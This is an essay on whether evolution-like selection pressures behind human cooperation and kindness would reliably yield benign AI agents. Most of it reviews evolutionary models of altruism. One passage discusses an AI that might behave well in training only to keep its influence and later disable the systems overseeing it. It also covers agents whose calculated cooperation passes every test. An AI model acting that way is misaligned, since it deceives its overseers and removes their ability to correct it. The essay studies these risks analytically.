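# Whether the selection pressures behind human kindness would reliably produce benign artificial agents

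## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human beings cooperate on a large scale, help strangers, and often care about one another without any further aim. The brains that make this possible evolved by natural selection. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents act as people would want them to, ask whether agents shaped by pressures like those on human ancestors would also turn out kind. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes some heritable variants leave more copies than others. For example, cheats tend to raise fewer children when their neighbours refuse to deal with them.

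The question draws on evolutionary biology, moral psychology and machine learning. Researchers in these fields use some of the same words to mean different things, which causes part of the disagreement.

### The argument from growing up among others

Nate Soares gives one of the clearest statements of the hopeful answer in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), although he rejects it. He reconstructs the argument from conversations and warns that he may be summarising it wrongly. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

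The argument starts from the fact that a powerful AI develops through training. Suppose that training places a young AI among other agents with their own desires, and that it benefits from treating them fairly and loses out when it doesn't. There may not be many ways for a mind to do well under those conditions, and one of the common ways may be to adopt kindness, compassion and respect for what others want as core goals. Proponents claim that this outcome, though not guaranteed, is "common enough" for developers who aim for it to get a young AI into "the right broad basin". A basin is a set of starting points from which a process ends up in roughly the same place.

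The supporting evidence comes from humans, among whom sociopathy has not become universal. People can spot cheats and those who want a deal but do not care about the other party, and such people do less well. Caring about others in a way that they can check therefore seems to be an advantage. An AI with the same trait might not share human tastes in art or humour, but on this view it would not need to.

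Soares reports a second version in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In this version, the AI's mind has to be small, so it must break its objectives into subgoals, perhaps much like human ones. It also lives among intelligent creatures who treat it differently depending on whether they can understand and trust it. Together, these pressures look much like the ones that gave people niceness, fairness and honesty. Soares accepts neither version, chiefly because he thinks many other kinds of mind could do the same work.

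### Behaviour and motive

Two hunters in a small band each share meat with an injured neighbour through a winter. One shares because the neighbour's hunger distresses her. The other shares because she expects the neighbour to recover, remember the help and tell others about it, which makes it more likely that she will get help when she needs it. They give the same amounts on the same days, earn the same reputation, and raise the same number of children. Natural selection cannot favour any inherited difference behind their motives here, because a motive affects how many descendants someone has only through what that person does. But if the neighbour will never hunt again and nobody else is watching, the first hunter will go on sharing and the second will have no reason to.

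Philosophers describe the difference as one between instrumental and ultimate desires. A person has an instrumental desire because satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best one is on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. An ultimate desire rests on no further desire, and every chain of instrumental desires has to end in one. The first hunter has an ultimate desire for her neighbour's welfare, or intrinsic concern, because she cares about it for its own sake. The second hunter's wish to feed the neighbour is instrumental.

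Biologists use "altruism" in another sense. They call an organism's behavior altruistic if it lowers the organism's own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, while raising the fitness of others. Even an organism with no mind can behave this way. A parent who loves a child for the child's own sake has an altruistic desire in the philosophers' sense, but acting on that desire usually raises the parent's own fitness. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, there is "no easy inference" from biological to psychological altruism, or from psychological to biological.

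A related distinction is between ultimate explanations and proximate mechanisms. An ultimate explanation is about why selection favoured a trait, for example because sharers found allies and left more children. A proximate mechanism is how the trait works inside the individual, for example as an emotion, a habit or a circuit in the brain. (Ultimate explanations are unrelated to ultimate desires.) The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, quoted in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, acknowledge that ultimate explanations of cooperation "remain silent as to the proximate motives" behind it. Both hunters fit the same ultimate explanation, so we cannot infer that cooperators cared about others just because selection favoured cooperation.

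The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks that if the meat arrives either way, the motive matters much less than people suppose. Philosophy Now's *Does Altruism Exist by David Sloan Wilson*, a review of his book, reports his argument that, just as we may prefer cash but should be willing to take a check, we may prefer altruistic feelings but should accept altruistic actions. The review's own example is a basketball player who passes to a teammate with a better shot, whatever her reasons. This is sensible for a basketball team, because the game stays the same, but a motive like the second hunter's stops producing helpful actions once circumstances change.

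Artificial agents face this kind of change when they leave training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the computations inside a network that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent according to a numerical reward, strengthens the patterns whose actions led to high reward. They consider a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model, and find three sorts of motive that fit this process about equally well. The agent might want the reward itself, or something close to it. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training to keep its influence. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the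 behavioral selection model*, points out that all three lead to the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards, when an agent of the second sort may start disabling the systems that oversee it. The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might be the larger influence.

Selection may still favour one motive over another. The two hunters are stipulated to behave identically, but real animals with different motives seldom behave identically in every situation. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, argue that pure calculation is often a poor way to decide whom to help. The answer depends on kinship, on the likelihood of repayment and on who punishes or rewards whom, and an animal rarely has the information or the brainpower to work all this out each time. A direct desire to help requires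 less of both. They expect selection to favour an innate desire where the occasion is easy to recognise, the sacrifice is small and the benefit is large, but the help needed varies too much for a reflex, as with a hungry child or an injured member of the group. This is the best reason to think that selection on behaviour might also shape motives. However, the argument depends on the limits of the animal's mind, so the pressure would be weaker on an agent that could calculate easily.

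### Evolution and learning

The argument that Soares reports moves between two processes without distinguishing them. The young mind that learns from rewards and penalties is learning within a lifetime, whereas the point about sociopathy concerns the spread of inherited variants over generations. Evolution shapes a genome, the genome builds a brain with certain innate drives and ways of learning, and that brain then acquires its habits and values from experience. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* therefore says that evolution did not set human values directly but set up the learning processes through which each person develops them.

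Engineers can build the same nesting in software. An outer-loop search is an evolution-like process that tries many agent designs, lets each one learn, and keeps the designs that score best. The search can vary parts of the design, including the reward function, which scores what happens to the agent and so shapes the goals it develops.

| In living things | In artificial agents |
|---|---|
| Evolution over generations | Outer-loop search over designs |
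| Innate drives, such as hunger or sympathy | Reward function |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training of a single agent |
| Adult habits and values | Learned behaviour and goals |

Either the outer or the inner process can run without the other. When a developer writes the reward function by hand and trains one agent on it, the lower three rows have counterparts but the top row does not. The selection that Mallen and Shlegeris describe belongs to the third row.

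Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give the nesting a precise form. They separate the fitness function *F*, by which the outer search judges a whole life, from the reward function *r*, from which the agent learns while it lives. If *h* is the history of an agent that learns from *r* in an environment drawn at random from some range, the optimal reward function is the one that makes average fitness as high as possible:

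*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

This definition does not require *r*\* to resemble *F*, and in their experiments it did not. In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many of these functions did better than any that rewarded only relief from hunger. The best one penalized thirst itself, giving a hungry agent −0.01 if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one also penalized thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents spent much more time free of thirst but gained little fitness.

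This small result supports part of the hopeful argument. An outer search can produce a drive towards something that its score doesn't include, so concern for others could in principle arise in an agent the way thirst did. But the grid contained no substitute for water, and the search considered only rewards that depended on hunger and thirst. Soares and his opponents disagree about whether kindness has substitutes.

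An animal could also acquire concern for others by learning. Piccinini and Schulz distinguish an innate disposition to want to help, such as the urge to soothe a crying baby, from a desire to help that an animal develops because helping has brought it rewards. They count the learned desire as a "nonclassical" kind of altruism, since the animal now wants the other's good and no longer works out its own advantage each time. They expect this kind where the value of helping varies between generations but stays stable within a lifetime. If they are right, learning driven by self-interest can produce an agent with unselfish desires, though whom the agent wants to help will depend on whom it was rewarded for helping.

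### Prosocial and benign

Prosociality is behaviour that benefits others, whatever its motive. Both hunters are prosocial by this definition, and so are the cells of a body, which have no motives but often benefit other cells at their own expense. A benign agent is one that does not seriously harm humans even when it could gain by doing so. This standard is harder to meet, and a thoroughly prosocial agent can fail it.

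It may fail through its motive, as the second hunter would if robbing the neighbour became safe and profitable. It may also fail through its scope of concern, the set of beings to whom its kindness extends. Members of a raiding party may be willing to die for one another and still attack a village. Piccinini and Schulz note that the intensity of human empathy depends on whether its target belongs to the group and has behaved fairly in the past. Artificial agents that had to cooperate with one another to score well might acquire real concern for one another, but that concern would extend to humans only if something in the process had caused it to.

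An agent could also be benign without being kind, if it felt nothing for anyone but would not do serious harm whatever the gain.

### What "reliably" demands

Selection reliably produces benign agents if any given run has a high chance of producing one. The claim that selection can produce benign agents is much weaker, since one good outcome would make it true however many bad ones there were. If developers ran the same process a hundred times and twenty runs ended in benign agents, someone who relied on the agent from a single run would have an 80% chance of relying on one that wasn't benign. The twenty good runs would help only someone who could identify them, and the case of the two hunters shows why that is hard. An agent that cares and an agent that calculates may both pass every test that looks like training. A real opportunity to profit from doing great harm would distinguish them,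 but nobody can safely offer one as a test.

Humans provide more evidence about the inner process than about the outer one. Each child who grows up is a new run of the inner process, with a broadly similar genome but a different family and culture. There have been billions of these runs, and most produced people with some concern for others, so there is a good deal of evidence about how reliably human learning, given human drives, leads to kindness. The human species as a whole is a single run of the outer process. It shows that evolution can produce such drives, but by itself it is only weak evidence about how often a second run, with different minds in a different environment, would produce them too.

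There are three competing positions. The first is that pressures like those on human ancestors, above all the need to earn others' trust, would commonly give artificial agents a kindness close enough to that of humans. The second, the outcome-space argument, is that many different minds could succeed under the same selection pressure, and few of them would be kind in the human sense. The third is that developers should find out how the human social instincts work and build suitable versions of those mechanisms into machines, instead of relying on an evolutionary process. Social instincts are the innate drives, such as sympathy or the wish for approval, from which human social and moral feelings grow.

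## How natural selection produced human cooperation and kindness

Kindness is a puzzling product of natural selection, because an animal that spends time and food on others should leave fewer descendants than a neighbour that accepts the help and gives nothing back. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes this problem and five solutions in a single notation. A cooperator gives up an amount of fitness *c* so that another individual gains an amount *b*. A defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit.

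Suppose eleven animals live together and five of them are cooperators. Each cooperator gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 3, split evenly among the other ten animals. A cooperator gets 1.2 from the other four cooperators and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.2. A defector gets 1.5 from the five cooperators and loses nothing. Defectors do better than cooperators whatever the mix, so they multiply until no cooperators remain. Yet each member of an all-cooperator group would gain 2, while the members of an all-defector group would gain nothing. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

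Cooperation can spread only if its benefits go to other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Nowak worked out how strong this tendency has to be under each of five mechanisms.

| Arrangement | Condition | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: animals help relatives | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity: the same two animals meet repeatedly | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting | Chance above 1/3 |
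| Indirect reciprocity: animals help those with a good reputation | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | Chance above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity: animals deal only with their neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection: groups compete | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups | Maximum group size less than twice the number of groups |

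These conditions describe only how animals behave and leave out their motives. To find out what sort of mind each arrangement favours, we have to ask what an animal would need to notice, remember and want to behave that way. Network reciprocity requires almost none of this, since cooperators who happen to live side by side prosper together even if they can't tell a cooperator from a defector. It may also matter little for people, since according to *Why humans might help strangers*, this kind of spatial structure does not seem to support cooperation in experiments.

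### Relatives

Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) begins with parental care. A gene that makes a parent feed its young can spread, even if it somewhat reduces the parent's own survival or later reproduction, because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. Hamilton noticed that a full sibling has the same one-half chance. Whether a gene spreads therefore depends on its effect on all its copies, whichever individuals carry them.

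Relatedness, *r*, is the fraction of genes that two individuals are expected to share through recent common ancestors. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene for helping loses *c* through the helper and gains *rb* through the relative, so it spreads when *rb* > *c*, which is known as Hamilton's rule. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, selection favours helping a full sibling, because *rb* is 1.5. For a first cousin *rb* is only 0.375, and *b* would have to exceed 8 for selection to favour helping. Under the same rule, selection can still favour a good deal of selfishness. In Hamilton's model, siblings take food and other necessities from one another whenever they can use at least half of what they take.

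Animals cannot inspect each other's genes, so they rely on rough cues to recognise kin, and selection seems to have made this recognition only as accurate as each species needed. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton discussed herring gulls, which accept a strange chick in the nest for two or three days after their own have hatched but drive it away by the end of the first week, roughly when chicks start to wander into neighbouring nests. Noddies, which nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn within four days. Gulls will also sit on very crude dummy eggs, since real eggs don't move between nests.

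Kin selection explains intrinsic concern more easily than most of the other accounts do. A parent's genes benefit when the child survives, whether or not the parent understands why, so a parent who wants the child to thrive needs no further aim. This concern responds to cues that usually indicate kinship, so it can be misdirected. Hamilton mentioned reports that emperor penguins that have lost a chick are very eager to foster another, which he considered an anomaly for the theory.

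Kin selection alone can't explain most human cooperation, because people help so many non-relatives. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* describes human cooperative networks as substantially broader than kinship networks, although kinship remains an important predictor of who helps whom.

### Returning favours

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals could evolve to help each other if they met repeatedly and returned favours. The simplest strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies whatever the other player did last. If the chance of another meeting is *w*, two players can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. Two tit-for-tat players each earn *b* − *c* every time, whereas a defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players do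 better against each other than a defector does against them if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose each act of help gives the recipient 3 points and takes 1 from the helper, and after each meeting the pair has an even chance of meeting again. They can then expect to meet twice. Each partner would gain 4 points by cooperating, while a defector would gain 3. If the chance of meeting again is only one in five, each cooperating partner would gain 2.5 points, less than the defector's 3.

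This threshold is the condition for cooperation to survive once it is common. Getting it started is harder, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 at every first meeting and gets nothing back. In the same example, by Nowak's formulas, the chance of meeting again would have to exceed 3/5 for a single cooperator to be more likely to take over a population of defectors than a mutation with no effect on fitness would be.

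Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, suggest an easier way for exchange to begin. Animals constantly benefit one another by accident. Someone who knows the way back to camp, for instance, loses little by letting a lost companion follow. If the companion rewards this, the guide has a reason to do it again, and neither has had to make a sacrifice without getting something in return. However, the guide must be able to recognize that she was rewarded because her action helped the companion. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that this ability is rare, and that its rarity may have hindered the evolution of exchange more than the sacrifice involved in helping did.

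Direct reciprocity favours minds that keep track of who has cooperated and who has defected, though they may do this through feelings. In *Emotions about People, Part 1*, a psychology lecture, Pinker matches emotions to moves in the game. Liking someone prompts the first cooperative move, gratitude returns a favour, and anger answers a defection. Guilt leads a cheat to offer something extra. Sympathy directs help to those most in need, because a small sacrifice does them the most good and earns the most gratitude. Tit-for-tat players who defect by mistake can fall into a long run of retaliation, so Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three with the numbers used here.

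Human reasoning also seems to include a mechanism that evolved to detect cheats in social exchange. Tooby and Cosmides review experiments in which people were good at spotting someone who had taken a benefit without meeting the condition for it. This mechanism did not pick out mistakes from which nobody profited, or generous people who had met the condition and then declined the benefit.

Bankers prefer to lend to people who don't need the money, because the desperate are the worst credit risks. Tooby and Cosmides call this the Banker's Paradox and argue that human ancestors faced a version of it. A hunter with a badly broken leg needs help more than ever and is less likely than ever to repay it, so a partner who cared only about repayment would desert her. Injury, illness and bad luck in hunting were common, and help at such times could decide whether someone lived. Exchanged favours do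 not explain well why people nurse sick friends, or why many are offended if a friend insists on paying them back at once.

### Reputation

Repayment can also come from a third party. In indirect reciprocity, one person helps another, and someone who saw or heard about it later helps the helper. Suppose that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and that they know a given person's reputation with probability *q*. Two cooperators each earn *b* − *c*. A defector gets help only from people who don't know her reputation, so she earns *b*(1 − *q*). Cooperation is stable against defectors when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which again simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

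The theory of indirect reciprocity explains why people help strangers they will never meet again and why they care so much about gossip. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) argue that indirect reciprocity leads to moral judgement and demands ever more intelligence, because people have to keep track of how others have treated one another. In simulations from *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018), direct reciprocity beat indirect reciprocity as long as the players had unlimited memory. Forms of indirect reciprocity could take over when direct reciprocity was absent or relied on flawed memory.

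Moral judgement that evolves in this way need not be gentle. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of rules for assigning reputations, and one simple rule emerged robustly. People earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and the opposite choices earn them a bad reputation. Under this rule, someone who fed a hungry person known to be a cheat would lose standing.

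Indirect reciprocity favours people who want others to think well of them, or who at least act as if they do. On its own, it gives them no reason to help when nobody will find out. Yet Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, report that most people in experiments commonly respect others' interests even when they are anonymous and would gain by ignoring them.

### Choosing partners

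In the models of direct reciprocity described above, two players cannot change partners and can only cooperate or retaliate. Baumard and colleagues think that the freedom to leave mattered more in human evolution. Their animal example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger "client" fish but can cheat by eating their mucus. A client doesn't need to punish a cheat, because it can swim to another cleaner. Clients also watch cleaners at work, and cleaners behave better when a potential client is nearby.

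Hunter-gatherers can leave too. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, people move camp so easily that one party to a quarrel often leaves before anyone has acknowledged it. Among the Chenchu of India, a man can usually join two or three other groups, but if he becomes known for a bad temper or antisocial behaviour, they may not let him stay long.

Partner choice can explain fairness as well as helpfulness. When two individuals have nobody else to work with, the weaker one does better to accept a very unequal split than to go without, so unfair arrangements can last. If both can easily find other partners, neither has to accept less than others would offer. If one role in a hunt takes three times as much effort as another, whoever takes the harder role should get three times the payoff, since otherwise she would do better to take the easy role in three hunts. Other researchers have tried to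 derive fairness from empathy, spite or chance. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* objects that their models treat fairness as equal shares, and that nobody has shown whether these models can account for shares in proportion to contribution.

There is good evidence that people choose partners in this way. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) report in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* that among the Martu of Australia, the most popular partners were the hunters who shared the most, not the most skilled ones. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) offered people a choice between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. People tended to choose the fair one, especially when wealth was likely to change.

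This explanation works less well for kindness towards people who have little to offer. If the selection pressure comes from competition for good partners, a person nobody wants as a partner does not contribute to it. In *From partner choice to equity*, a commentary on the paper by Baumard and colleagues, Warneken raises the related objection that human fairness characteristically involves setting merit aside to help the needy. Baumard and colleagues accept part of this. They say that partner choice selects for a disposition to be fair, and that self-sacrifice must have come from other pressures if it evolved at all. Few people would want to hunt with someone who was ready to sacrifice her partners for the greater good.

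### Why real concern can beat calculation

A person who helps others only for personal gain, like the hunter who shared meat only for what it would bring her, could do everything that partner choice, as described so far, rewards. The economist Robert Frank gave the best-known argument that such a person would still lose out to someone who really cared, in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Trivers had sketched the idea in 1971, in a passage that Baumard and colleagues quote. He suggested that a person who makes amends out of self-interest may cheat later, when the odds look better, so selection may favour distrusting them.

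Baumard and colleagues illustrate the argument with two possible partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when doing so benefits him, while Ann respects them because she thinks they matter in themselves. A chance to cheat safely will eventually arise, and Bob is more likely to take it, so anyone who can tell them apart will choose Ann. Her conscience makes her give up the gains from safe cheating, but it also leads others to choose her for partnerships that Bob misses.

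Suppose a partnership is worth 4 to each member, and a safe chance to cheat within it is worth another 1. Ann wouldn't cheat even when it was safe, so she earns 4. Bob would, so he earns 5 if someone chooses him and nothing if they see through him. If people never mistake Ann for someone like Bob, she does better on average as long as they see through Bob more than one time in five. People don't have to be very good at reading motives for Ann to do better, but if they can't read them at all, Bob does better.

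One reason Bob can't imitate Ann perfectly is that he has to judge correctly, every time, whether anyone will find out. A single mistake may ruin his reputation with a whole community, because people gossip. Another reason is that people can infer his motives from small details of his behaviour. Baumard and colleagues describe an experiment by Philip Tetlock and others, in which people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought best of an administrator who chose the boy quickly. Hesitating can provoke outrage even when the administrator chooses the boy, because it suggests that he seriously considered choosing the money. When the choice was between two boys' lives, people preferred an administrator who took a long time. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* cites further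 studies in which adults chose partners with good intentions even when those intentions had led to bad outcomes.

Frank applied the same reasoning to promises and threats. A promise is more believable from someone who would feel guilty about breaking it, and a threat is more convincing from someone who gets angry enough to carry it out even when doing so hurts them. In both cases the emotion helps the person by committing them to something that someone weighing only their own interests would back out of. The argument therefore applies to vengefulness as well as kindness.

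It also has a limit that Frank himself pointed out. Checking other people's motives takes effort. If almost everyone is honest, few will bother to check, and opportunists can do well until checking becomes worthwhile again. So Frank expected a lasting mixture of honest people and opportunists. The contest between them may also grow more sophisticated. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out that reciprocity rewards cheating, cheating rewards better detection, and better detection rewards ways of escaping it.

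Researchers who accept the argument disagree about which motive it favours. Piccinini and Schulz, as the last section described, think that a direct desire to help saves the effort of calculating. Heintz and colleagues think this saving is small for humans, who are very good at predicting what others will do. They put more weight on serious mistakes, such as cheating in the false belief that nobody is watching, and on the ability of others to read intentions. But they conclude that humans may have evolved a wish for esteem, including their own. A person with this wish judges her own conduct as a wary partner would and wants to approve of it. This would explain a common finding in experiments on dishonesty, that people cheat when they have a clear incentive but only by a little, so that they can still think of themselves as honest. Baumard and colleagues favour a genuine concern for fairness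 instead.

Neither motive is quite the same as caring how another person's life goes. Still, the commitment argument gives a further reason to think that selection can shape motives as well as behaviour. The hopeful answer about artificial agents relies on this argument, which requires that others can detect motives, that motives are hard to fake, and that those choosing can refuse.

### Depending on one another for food

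Partner choice gives people reasons to be good partners, but it is a weaker explanation of why they stand by a partner in trouble. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012), the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues propose that early humans came to rely on foods, such as large game, that nobody could get alone. Each forager then had a direct interest in keeping her partners alive and well. In the second step they propose, as groups grew and competed with one another, people extended this concern from particular partners to the whole group and developed shared norms.

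The first step has the same logic as Hamilton's rule, with a stake in place of relatedness. If I lose a fraction *s* of whatever my partner loses, I gain by helping her when *sb* > *c*, where *b* is what she gains and *c* is what I give up. If she gains 3 and I give up 1, a stake above one third is enough. She doesn't have to repay me or even know that I helped, because I benefit from her being able to hunt tomorrow.

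Some evidence for this account comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues reported in 2011 that three-year-olds who had worked together for a reward often evened out an unequal split. They did so less often when they had worked side by side on separate tasks or had found the rewards. Chimpanzees did not share more after working together. The result fits an evolved link between joint work and sharing, though the children may have learned to share this way from adults.

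Tooby and Cosmides reach a similar idea through the Banker's Paradox. A partner who is easy to replace is easy to abandon, but one who offers something nobody else can is worth saving even when it takes considerable sacrifice. If they are right, people should want to be valued for their distinctive qualities and feel jealous of rivals with the same talents. They should also pay close attention to who helped them in bad times, because true friends and fair-weather friends behave much alike in good times.

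Such ties can also reinforce themselves. If you value me highly, you will work hard to keep me alive, which makes you valuable to me. I then have more reason to protect you, which gives you more reason to value me. Tooby and Cosmides think a slight initial preference could grow into a very deep attachment this way. They expect people in such friendships to enjoy helping without seeking anything in return, because losing a friend is worse than doing a favour that is never returned.

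This is the clearest route from selection to an agent that cares about someone outside its family. However, the concern is for particular people, and selection favoured it because they were hard to replace, so someone easily replaced would have received less of it. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments that tested their predictions about wanting to be irreplaceable, so this part of the theory rests mostly on how well it fits everyday experience.

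### Competition between groups

Humans also cooperate in groups too large for all members to know each other, and some people risk their lives for such groups. Many researchers explain this by selection between groups as well as within them. In their account, altruists can lose out to selfish members within every group and still become more common overall if groups with more altruists grow faster.

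In a hypothetical example, two groups each have a hundred people, and each person would have two children without help. The altruists' work gives each person up to five more children, in proportion to the share of altruists in the group, but each altruist has one child fewer because of the effort.

| | Altruists at the start | Children per altruist | Children per selfish member | Altruists among the children |
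|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 5 | 6 | 400 of 520 (77%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 | 3 | 40 of 280 (14%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 440 of 800 (55%) |

Altruists become rarer in both groups but more common in the population, because the first group has almost twice as many children as the second. The effect depends on the groups starting with different numbers of altruists. If each had begun with fifty, the altruists' share of the population would have dropped to 44%. If the same two groups continued, altruists would become rarer in each until they vanished. To prevent this, new groups have to keep forming, some with many more altruists than others. In Nowak's model, this happens because a group splits when it reaches a certain size, while another group dies out.

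Biologists have argued for decades about whether this happened in human evolution. Part of the disagreement is over which terms to use for the same events. In the example, an altruist's group is 68% altruists on average, and a selfish person's group is 32%. The difference, 0.36, works just like relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. Nowak notes that the mathematics of kin selection has grown to cover any similarity between those who interact, whether or not they are family, so it can be used to compare different mechanisms.

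They also disagree about facts. People who move between groups make them genetically more alike, which weakens selection between them. *Simulation of group selection models*, a post by someone who began running such simulations in the late 1980s, describes several versions, including one in which altruists fight for their group's territory. Altruism won in that version only with unrealistic settings, and the post concludes that genetic group selection alone could not have produced human altruism or warfare. In a survey published in 2023, many anthropologists and psychologists said that group selection had contributed to human evolution. The author was surprised by this, since "all quantitative models conclude the opposite".

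The economist Samuel Bowles concluded from genetic data on hunter-gatherers and evidence about ancient warfare that competition between groups could have favoured altruism. In his models, customs such as food sharing help altruism spread by reducing the advantage that selfish people have within a group. Researchers disagree about how different early human groups were and how often one replaced another, and the evidence on both is thin. If war did favour altruism towards one's own group, it may also have favoured hostility to outsiders.

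### Norms and punishment

Selection between groups faces fewer obstacles when the groups differ in culture rather than genes. Someone who marries into a neighbouring group brings her genes, but she may soon adopt its customs. Groups can therefore stay culturally distinct even when many people move between them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed this theory of cultural group selection, argue that customs which help a group can also spread when the group conquers its neighbours, when it attracts migrants or when others copy it. Cultural evolution, leadership, reward and punishment also played important roles, according to the paper on the group selection simulations.

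Punishment can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish person. If people lose 1 by contributing to a hunt and 2 by being punished for shirking, everyone does better to contribute. But punishers also lose something by punishing, so people who contribute without punishing get the same benefits and end up better off. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson pointed out in 2003 that this disadvantage is smaller than the one cooperators face when shirkers go unpunished. Cooperators bear the burden of contributing however many others cooperate, while punishers lose out only when there is someone to punish. Once shirkers are rare, punishers are barely worse off than other cooperators, and even weak selection between groups may be enough to maintain them.

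Nowak doubts that punishment is a separate explanation of cooperation, because the models available in 2006 all relied on reputation, group selection or networks to explain how punishers persist. On this view, punishment increases cooperation that another mechanism has made possible.

Punishment can also enforce rules that help nobody. Boyd and Richerson showed in the early 1990s that almost any rule can persist once people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. In experiments that Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran in sixteen cities, some participants paid to punish people who had contributed more than they themselves had. So on this account, selection favours people who learn the local rules, feel bound by them and get angry at those who break them. Whether such people are kind depends a good deal on the rules they grow up with.

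### Self-domestication

Besides helping one another, people are remarkably calm in company. They can sit packed together among strangers, which chimpanzees could not do. The anthropologists Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham explain this by self-domestication, the idea that selection against aggression made humans tamer, much as it did dogs, but without anyone breeding them.

Hare stresses the advantages of friendliness, which let people tolerate one another, communicate and learn from a wider circle. Wrangham's *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) proposes a harsher cause, the killing of violent bullies by weaker members of their group, who could plan together once they had language. Over many generations, these executions would have removed men who lost their tempers easily. Wrangham distinguishes this reactive aggression, a response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned and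 unemotional. Compared with other apes, humans show little reactive aggression but a good deal of proactive aggression, including the executions themselves.

Supporters of the self-domestication hypothesis note that human faces became shorter and brow ridges smaller over the past few hundred thousand years, and that domestic animals often differ from their wild relatives in similar ways. They also cite an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, in which researchers bred foxes only for tameness and reported that floppy ears and patchy coats appeared too. The comparison is weaker than it once seemed, because Kathryn Lord and colleagues showed in 2019 that the foxes came from farm stock that people had been breeding for decades, and that some of these traits were present before the experiment began.

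Self-domestication may explain why people tolerate being close enough to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why they care about each other. A tame animal is slow to attack and may still be indifferent to whether its neighbour eats.

### An order, and a primate to begin with

Few researchers now think that any one of these pressures produced human kindness alone. They disagree about how much each contributed, especially competition between groups, but the accounts are largely compatible and several depend on one another.

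These pressures also seem to have arisen in a rough order. Our ancestors were primates who already nursed helpless infants, knew one another as individuals and lived in groups, so selection could build on existing attachment and social memory. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that helping relatives favoured the ability to recognise how an action benefits someone else, and that exchange between non-relatives could then build on this ability. They add that it also makes extortion and revenge possible. Reputation became far more powerful with language, because people could then hear about things they hadn't seen. Baumard and colleagues' account also requires two stages. In the first, self-interested people learn to share fairly because others would leave them if they didn't. A person with a real concern for fairness can gain an advantage only after that, but she can do so even if she is the first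 to have it, because others are already looking for reliable partners.

These developments changed *b*, *c*, *w* and *q*, which Nowak's formulas treat as fixed. Hunting large animals raised the benefit of having a partner, gossip raised the chance of knowing someone's reputation, and punishment left defectors worse off. The formulas give the conditions under which cooperation could spread at each stage, but they don't predict that it would take the form of guilt, sympathy or love. That also depended on the emotions these primates already had.

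## The case that similar pressures would produce kind machines

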